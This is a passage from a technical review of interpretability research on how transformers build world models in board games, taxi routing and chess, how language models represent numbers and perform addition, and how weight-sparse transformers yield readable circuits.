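| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

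The first network was good at its job, since 97% of its routes between new pairs of endpoints were the shortest possible. Replacing turns caused the same kind of collapse as in Othello. The next table gives the share of games or routes that stayed valid when random legal moves replaced the network's own:

| Training data | No replacements | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
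| Othello, random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, altered shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Even the network trained on random walks produced only 51% valid routes when Vafa and colleagues replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their procedure used the real streets wherever it could and added a false street only when a route made an illegal turn, choosing the one that let the route continue for as long as possible. The resulting maps contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or would have had to pass over others, even for the network trained on random walks. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn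 from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just isolated random errors. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks and came to a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They found a direction in the residual stream for almost every intersection by averaging the activations at that intersection and subtracting the overall average. To test the directions, they took taxis one move from their destination and changed the represented position to another intersection one move from that destination. The network's next turn was then usually correct for the new position.

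| Measure | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where changing the position worked in most cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly after a legal turn | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering towards a chosen direction | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

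The last row refers to what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. All three networks have one and use it. When a network is trained only on efficient routes, the direction of the destination predicts most turns, and a detailed map adds little.

The network trained on random walks has a good map but sometimes loses its place on it. Its thousands of intersection directions lie mostly in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, another intersection can become more active, and the network then chooses a turn that would be legal there. This is usually harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. (In Othello, the later test with random labels by Vafa and colleagues found a similar tendency to group boards by their legal moves.)

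The signal is weakest when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes meet both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the routes used to draw the map. Repeatedly forcing unlikely turns also leads to such positions. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

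They also questioned the compression test. They took pairs of 12-move routes that ended at the same intersection and changed only the destination. As the destination moved farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network represented the correct position after both routes in 99.8% of cases. The network made more mistakes in longer continuations, and one mistake is enough to fail the test. The score of 0.50 for random walks is therefore poor evidence of a faulty map. The low scores of the other two networks are harder to attribute to the test, since their internal maps also look weak.

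### Chess games by ordinary players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship Othello network did poorly because it was trained on too few games. Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times the number in the main Othello championship collection. The networks read the games as text, one character at a time, and were trained only to predict the next character.

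The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this internal board to choose moves, Karvonen erased from it a piece the network was about to move. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 41% to 92%. So training on human games can produce a readable internal board that affects the network's moves, though the edit also blurred the positions of other pieces.

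Human games also contain information that random games lack, such as the strength of the players. A linear probe on the trained chess network could tell players with Elo ratings below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Estimating strength helps predict moves because weak and strong players choose different ones.

This complicates tests on unusual positions. Against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, the larger network scored 69.6% from the normal starting position but only 16.7% after 20 random moves. In a sample of games that began with random moves, the strength probe classified 99.4% as games between weak players. When Karvonen added a vector for high skill to the activations, the 16.7% score rose to 43.2%. Part of the drop evidently came from the network imitating weak players. Such imitation can't explain illegal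 moves, because weak players' recorded games don't contain any.

### A closer match between random and human games

Karvonen had no chess network trained on random games for comparison. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) supplied one in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, along with the closest match in the number of games. They trained 86-million-parameter networks on several datasets, with three passes through each. Starting from openings in the training data, they let an opponent play random legal moves as White and recorded whether the network ever answered with an illegal move.

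| Training games | Legal moves on similar test games | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 61% |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 96.4% | 72% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 9% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.8% | 12% |
| 16 million human, from Lichess | 99.9% | 5% |

With equal numbers of games, the network trained on random games did somewhat better, but the gap was far smaller than in Othello. The random games were longer, with 29% more moves in total. Training on more data helped much more than training on random games, and the network trained on 16 million human games had the best result in the table.

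That network was less reliable in unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity built a stronger opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. It succeeded in about 39% of games from familiar openings, counting cases where the network wrongly predicted the end of the game, and in 86% after 60 random opening moves. Training on random games did not prevent these failures. The same opponent succeeded in 97% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games.

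Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, are more optimistic. Their 270-million-parameter network consistently chose valid moves in positions very different from its training data. They also tested it on Chess960, a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. A plain list of moves can't describe a shuffled start, so the network presumably receives the position itself and can apply the rules without first working out where the pieces are. The other networks seem to make their mistakes in that step.

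### How a readable board can coexist with illegal moves

A probe may find information that a network hardly uses. On the taxi network trained on shortest paths, a trained linear probe identified the intersection with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for Beckmann and colleagues' simpler averages. But changing the position along the probe's directions produced the right turn in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averages. The probe recovered the position well, but the network's later layers relied more on something else.

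Balogh and Jelasity found a more direct example in chess. One of their opponents chose moves that would make the probe misread the board. When this opponent provoked illegal moves from the network trained on Lichess games, only 19% of those moves were legal on the board that the probe had read. They also found that the directions in the last layer that mattered for the probe's output were almost at right angles to those that mattered for the next move.

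Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board representation has little causal role in most of their networks. Karvonen's edits suggest that it does have one, but both results can be right. Karvonen edited middle layers and labelled pieces relative to the player whose turn it was, while Balogh and Jelasity read the last layer and labelled pieces by colour. By the last layer, a network may already have used the board representation to choose a move.

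Transformers also don't need to keep a complete record of the state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that attention can look up any earlier token when a prediction requires it, so next-token training doesn't force a network to summarise the past. They added a second task, predicting the network's next internal state from only its current internal state and the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi networks of equal size, both trained on random walks, one with the extra task and one without. With the extra task, the probe for the next intersection improved from 81.9% to 94.8%, but the share of successful routes under forced detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. Changing the training routes made a much larger difference than adding the task.

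### Quantity, coverage and purpose

The networks trained on random data usually had more of it. In Othello, the ratio was nearly 180 to 1, and Yuan and Søgaard's later study had a similar imbalance, with 132,588 championship games and 23.8 million random ones. Quantity can't explain everything, though. The taxi network trained on altered shortest paths had the same architecture as the large one trained on random walks, and it processed more training tokens, 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. Its map was still much worse. (It saw fewer distinct routes, because it made five passes through a smaller dataset.)

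The usual explanation is coverage. *Agentic Large Language Models* argues that a model recovers the structure of a world only as far as its data require, and that human games and sensible taxi routes cover only a small part of the possible states. This fits the sudden collapse after a few replaced moves. But the data need not include every kind of game, because the network that Li and colleagues trained without one of the four opening moves still hardly ever broke the rules. Seeing all the local patterns may be enough. Random data can have gaps too, such as long taxi routes that are still far from their destination.

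There seems to be no replication that retrains the Othello or taxi networks with the amount of data fixed and only the coverage changed. Experiments of this kind do exist in robotics and navigation:

- *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained networks to predict what a robot would observe next. The training sets shared 200 expert demonstrations and added 1,000 further episodes, from either a more varied or a less varied controller. The more varied episodes led to smaller prediction errors on both tasks.
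- *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) matched two training sets in size and source, but one contained more examples near doorways. Success at navigation rose from 7% to 60%.

These results support coverage as a cause, although the networks have different tasks from the Othello networks. More expert data can also supply some of the missing coverage. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026), a network trained on 150 expert runs through a simple set of rooms predicted the expert's usual next step regardless of the action specified, while one trained on 300,000 runs responded to the specified action. Experts vary enough that rare actions appear in a large enough dataset, which may be why 16 million human chess games worked so much better than 112,000 Othello games.

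Purpose is harder to separate from coverage. A game record shows only the move a player chose, so a legal but terrible move looks much like an illegal one, because neither appears. Balogh and Jelasity tried to remove this problem by training some networks to predict all the legal moves in each position. Against the random opponent, the Lichess network trained this way made an illegal move in 15% of games, compared with 5% for the ordinary Lichess network. But its games lasted about 2.6 times as long, so the rate per move was roughly the same. Showing the network every legal move in human positions therefore didn't clearly help, though the same change didn't reduce illegal moves for the network trained on 500,000 random games either.

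Researchers also have less ground truth when players choose their moves with a purpose. They can calculate the ideal output for random Othello games, but for human games nobody can write down the correct probability that a player of a given strength will choose a particular move. Because researchers know the rules and the board, they can still check a proposed account of how a network trained on human games represents the board, but they have no exact answer for checking how it chooses among the legal moves.

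## Addition in language models trained on text

The networks that learned addition modulo 113 were small and had no other task, which helped researchers read out their algorithm. A language model is large, and it learns to add from text that also teaches it many other tasks, using the same weights for all of them. Researchers still know the right answer to every sum, though, and they can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100.

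Much of the research uses models whose tokenizers give each small number its own token, so the model can produce a whole answer such as 95 in a single step. Three such models are GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested each of them on 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

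### Numbers on a helix

To see how GPT-J represents numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on single numbers and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The period is how far one has to count before the wave repeats, so a wave of period 10 tracks the last digit and a wave of period 2 tracks whether the number is even. For numbers below 100, another component rose in a nearly straight line with the number. They added a wave of period 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Each number a then has nine coordinates:

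a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This is called a generalised helix because a point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix. Linear regression finds the matrix that maps the nine coordinates to a vector in the residual stream.

The helix could fit the number vectors well even if the model didn't use it. To test whether it does, they ran GPT-J on a sum such as 36 + 59, then on the same sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the vector at the first number with the helix's approximation of the vector for 36. If the helix keeps the information the model needs, the logit of 95 should rise by as much as it does with the real vector. The table gives the average rise at the best layer.

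| Inserted vector | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real one | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine strongest components of the activations | 6.13 |
| Nine powers of a | 3.09 |

The helix therefore carries about 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal role. The helix did less well on some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it recovered 5.16 out of 7.86, while the activations' nine strongest components recovered 6.65. GPT-J's representation of numbers evidently has some structure that the helix leaves out.

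### From two numbers to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the Clock, the trigonometric algorithm from the small networks, in four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

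There is good evidence for most of this. At some layers, the nine-coordinate helix for a + b was a better substitute for the vector at the last position than that vector's 27 strongest components were. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the effect of all 448. When all but 4,587 neurons (about 1% of the total) were set to their average values, the model still completed 80% of the test sums.

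They then replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. This preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs. Each neuron's formula has 27 fitted numbers, so there are about 124,000 in all. That is far fewer than the number of neuron values across all 10,000 sums, but more than the 10,000 answers.

The evidence is weakest for the third step, in which the MLPs combine two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how this happens, though they suspect the MLPs use the same identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. This step is what would distinguish the Clock from other methods, because a model that represents all its numbers as helices will produce a helix for a + b however it computes the sum, even with a lookup table. Their experiments are therefore much better evidence for how GPT-J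 represents numbers than for how it adds them. They also found that the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different kind of MLP.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and found less orderly mechanisms. They tested all four basic operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama 3.

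Patching showed which attention heads and MLPs matter in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Keeping only these preserved 96% of the model's performance, as measured by the right answer's logit. A linear probe could read the answer only at the last position and only from layer 16 on, so the neuron-by-neuron analysis focused on the MLPs in those layers. Around 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were enough to get the sums right.

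Many of these neurons follow a pattern that a person can name. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number, or when the two numbers are equal. For 226 − 68, several neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, the same term another team used for Othello-GPT.

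They could assign 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule. The standard was fairly loose, because a neuron qualified if its most activating inputs overlapped by more than 60% with the inputs the rule covers. Deleting all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other problems.

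We can't tell which problems the model gets wrong just by knowing which rules apply. Nikankin and colleagues found that wrong answers had more relevant neurons on average than right ones, though they had expected too few. Total support for the correct answer was slightly lower when the model was wrong. The errors seem to depend on how strongly each neuron responds, which isn't included in the names of the rules.

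The rules also developed differently from the algorithm in the small networks, which replaced memorised answers. In saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, the final set of neurons built up gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. Deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of an earlier mechanism. (Pythia was already fairly good at arithmetic by step 23,000, so an earlier switch would have gone unnoticed.)

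### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, splits addition into two parallel paths. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how the model adds 36 and 59. One path produces a rough estimate of around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

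Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, including the carry. They also found that the internal feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in texts that contain no written sum. In one of these, a journal citation, the feature helped the model predict the final 5 of 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. The journal's first volume would be dated 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36.

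The 2026 paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks for the same kinds of feature in Llama-3.1-8B. It reports single neurons that track the last digit of the sum and others that track its tens digit, and notes that they match the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues described. The paths in Claude and the bag of heuristics in Llama therefore look like the same sort of mechanism, described with different tools.

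### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement about circles and heuristics also arises because the circles describe the vectors in the residual stream, while the heuristics describe the neurons that read and write those vectors. For example, a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 4 follows a simple rule about remainders, but it also reads one point on the circle of period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

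Some heuristics don't fit the circles well. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 can't be following a wave that repeats every 100, because it would then also respond to results between 250 and 280. It would have to depend on the straight part of the helix or a longer wave.

The deeper conflict is whether the neurons work together. In the small networks, the neurons for one frequency had evenly spread phases, and each made sense as part of a sum over all of them, so the network can be described briefly. The rules in a bag of heuristics have no such relationship. Knowing half of them reveals little about the rest, so a description has to list them individually. A model may also contain some of each. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes, for a related task, that heuristics and exact computation can coexist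 in the same model.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account so far in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order, and the weekdays on another. Since small transformers add by rotating around a circle, the natural guess was that Llama starts at August and moves six twelfths of the way around. The step from December to January would then need no special handling.

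To find the month six months after August, Llama instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February.

The model's errors suggest this. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most of the mistakes came on questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. These questions would be no harder than the others on a circle with twelve positions. The model was also surprisingly bad at explicit sums modulo 7, 12 and 24.

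To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues searched for small sets of directions that each carry one piece of information. An optimisation procedure picks the directions so that copying a vector's coordinates along them from one prompt to another changes the answer as predicted. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last position, just before the MLP in layer 18, this worked nearly every time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for months was about 80 points lower, and directions that carry the answer started to work instead. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain addition led to the same layer.

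Probes found the month circle at every layer at the position of the input month, but at the last position they didn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The probes searched only the five strongest components of the activations, so they could have missed a faint circle.

Patching between tasks gives stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer coordinates from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Equivalent patches worked at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks, and on the months task they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch.

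In the reverse patch, copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model output 14, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after patching the model still output 3 and 15. A circle of twelve positions would have put both sums at the same point. The patch produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100.

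The patch also helps explain some of Llama's mistakes. When the model got a months question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the conversion happens.

### The "+100" echo

The answers that were too high by 100 arose because a patch that should produce 14, for example, also makes 114 more likely, and sometimes the model answers 114 instead. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit for calendar questions, because the totals are always small.

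The periods of the waves support the same conclusion. Probes trained on plain addition found waves of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at layer 18. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are the same point on every circle. The next table shows scores for some candidate answers to 6 + 8, calculated as in the small networks by taking the cosine of each candidate's distance from 14 on each circle. The circles are weighted equally, which may not be true in a real model.

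| Candidate | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **6** |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.1 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The short periods rule out close neighbours of 14, such as 15, and the longer ones rule out numbers with the same last digit. No combination of these circles can separate 14 from 114, so for ordinary sums above 100 the model must use other information, perhaps the straight part of the helix.

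Feucht and colleagues also used the probes to change the total in calendar questions. For "four months after March", they moved the activations from 7 to 6 on the circles, which should turn July into June. This steering worked on all the tasks, although they had trained the probes only on plain sums. But they had to scale the circles up to ten times their usual size, so later layers apparently also use information that the probes miss.

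### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has about 14,000 neurons. Feucht and colleagues picked out those whose output lies largely along the directions that carry the answer. They found 28 for plain addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for hours, months and weekdays, except one for hours, were among the 28 for plain addition.

Deleting the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Deleting all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%, and most of that loss was on sums of two large numbers. The selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

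Each of the 28 neurons responds at one of the six periods and writes to the circle of the same period. In Llama, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the two results. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 use one factor to read the starting point and the other to read the interval. For example, one factor of a period-5 neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, and the starting hour plus the interval then also leaves a remainder of 1.

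So each circle has its own small addition problem. In *a geometric calculator*, an explainer from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, 6 + 8 becomes 1 + 3 = 4 on the circle of period 5. Each neuron contributes an arrow on its circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the total. Two neurons handle odd and even, and without them, probability moved from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers.

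This explains much of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, although in a different model. Small networks with ReLU neurons had to approximate multiplication by combining many neurons, but Llama's neurons multiply directly. It's less clear how this works for plain addition, where each of the 28 neurons reads both numbers through both factors.

It also narrows the dispute about heuristics. The period-5 neuron on its own follows the sort of rule that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued, but the neurons that share a period together compute a position on a circle, so at this layer they are parts of an algorithm rather than independent rules. However, these 28 neurons are all in one layer, while the catalogue had 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. The later layers, which turn a total into an answer, may still be closer to a bag of heuristics.

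### A shared operation and a misleading circle

The model represents the months on a circle that reflects how they are related, but it adds in base 10 rather than on the circle. The modular-addition results had made addition on the circle look like the obvious algorithm. Checking the model's answers could not show which method it used, because both give the same month. Feucht and colleagues could tell them apart only by moving the intermediate result into a task where 2 and 14, which stand for the same month, are different answers.

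More encouragingly for people who want to read networks trained on natural data, the model doesn't need a separate adder for each of its many tasks. A circuit that researchers understand in plain sums, where they can test every input, also explains part of how the model handles calendar questions. Clean, artificial questions can therefore reveal a mechanism that the model also uses elsewhere. However, the researchers studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

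Queloz and Beckmann argue that a general circuit like this one justifies trusting the model on new problems, as long as the model uses the circuit and the circuit controls the output. Recent work suggests that models often don't meet this condition.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in words. The models, which included the fairly recent Qwen-3 and OLMo-3, had up to 32 billion parameters. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English number words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian. For each format, the team listed the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most. Of the neurons on the digit or English list, only about 15% were on both, and the overlap was even smaller for the other languages. When a problem in words hardly engaged the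 neurons for digits, the answer was nearly always wrong.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found more neurons shared among plain sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama 3 models. They took problems that a model had solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons repaired almost none. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the successful run had already computed the answer and the activations were copied at the position where the answer appears. The experiment shows that the same neurons carry the answer in both formats, but it doesn't explain what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

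According to *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026), training can improve a model's base-10 representations without teaching it a procedure that extends to more digits, and accuracy still collapses as the numbers get longer. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that this happens because the text used to train large models never required them to learn a systematic carry. A small transformer trained on multiplication, with a separator before each digit of the answer, did develop an explicit representation of the carry.

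### Can one remove memorised text and keep arithmetic?

If a language model uses a general procedure for arithmetic, it should still be able to do arithmetic after its memorised text is removed. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

Merullo and colleagues' method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. A direction that many inputs use has fairly high curvature on average. A direction that serves a single memorised passage may have very high curvature for that passage, but one passage hardly affects the average. They therefore split the MLP weights in three late layers into directions, ranked them by average curvature and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. The table shows how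 much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was surprisingly specific. On a problem asking for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, with 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

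Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised the sums, or arithmetic may depend on precise directions that few other inputs use. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations because it ranks directions by how widely the model uses them, not by whether they implement a rule. The results for facts also depended on how common the relation was. Accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive.

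The 28 neurons in Llama make the second explanation more plausible. A compact adder that is unused on most text would probably have a low average curvature, even if it was general. The comparison is indirect, since OLMo-2 is a different model and the edits were in late layers. Still, the loss of arithmetic is poor evidence that the model had memorised its sums.

### Do newer models still use circles?

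GPT-J dates from 2021. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) examined a newer model, Gemma4-12B-it, in *Beyond the Readout*. The model accepts text and images, and it writes numbers one digit at a time, so an answer like 52 takes two steps.

They used the same kind of search as Feucht and colleagues and found 22 directions in layer 43 of Gemma's 48 that control the answer. The 11 that looked most like Fourier features recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Circles evidently describe this part of Gemma poorly. But layer 43 is close to the output, where the model is about to output a digit, so the result doesn't rule out an adder that uses circles in an earlier layer.

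The newer model seems to compute the whole number before it outputs the first digit. Nine of the 22 directions affect which digit comes next, and the other 13 have almost no effect on that digit. Juan and colleagues took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the coordinates along those 13 directions. The first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6% of cases the second changed to match the other number.

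Gemma also uses similar representations of numbers across kinds of input, though the match is less direct than in Llama. Juan and colleagues learned directions from typed sums and applied them to pictures of sums, and vice versa. These directions had 53.2% of the effect of directions learned on the target format, or 91.4% after a rotation and a change of scale. A probe trained on one kind of input could therefore miss much of the same information in another. They found the same pattern in Ministral-3-14B.

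The choice of tokenizer may matter as much as the age of the model. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), waves appear in the number representations of all kinds of language models, but only some combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser let a linear probe separate the numbers by remainder. In models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determined whether the waves appeared.

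## Sparse models of code and text: imposing the conditions by design

A language model can contain readable parts, such as Llama's 28 addition neurons, but researchers had to pick those neurons out from thousands of others. Two lines of work try to make such parts easier to find. One trains transformers with so few connections that each task can use only a handful. The other splits the weights of a trained network into simple pieces, each needed on few inputs.

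### Training with nearly all weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

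A neuron with only a few connections has little room to mix unrelated features, which limits superposition. Sparsity also gives individual coordinates of the residual stream a meaning, because mixing them would make zero weights nonzero. In an ordinary transformer, such mixing is harmless.

Language models wrote the training text, so it was not quite natural data. Of its 35 billion tokens, 10 billion were simple, repetitive code, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make circuits easier to see in small models. They also gave the network a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store these pairs.

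They then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations, one of them correct. For each task, an optimisation procedure searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The procedure deleted a node by freezing it at its average value over the training data, and the remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability for the correct continuation.

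Compared with dense models that predict code equally well, the sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller.

### Closing a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The tokenizer joins the mark to its bracket, so the string opens with `("` or `('` and closes with `")` or `')`. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

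1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both opening tokens, so it detects a quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the detector to decide where to attend. At the last token it therefore attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the recorded type to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of `")` and a negative value raises that of `')`.

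The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think that someone could have found it without knowing the task. They are less hopeful about a second circuit, which decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. Its six channels have 283 edges, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217.

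The list circuit can be tested by predicting the model's mistakes, which was not possible with the addition networks because they made almost none. To measure how deeply a list is nested, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the unpruned model did. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets instead of one. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar average.

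### The price of sparsity

Among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones have smaller circuits but predict code less well. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent this. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the block-multiplying units can do about 989 trillion operations a second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion.

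Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They hope for readable models up to the level of GPT-3, but they could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe doing so as a challenge. The transformers in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), which predict steps in computer-checked proofs, are larger, with about 416 million weights. But at most 90% of those weights are zero, which would leave roughly 42 million nonzero.

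A sparse model may still help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models together, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In the sparse model, they switched the channel that records the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

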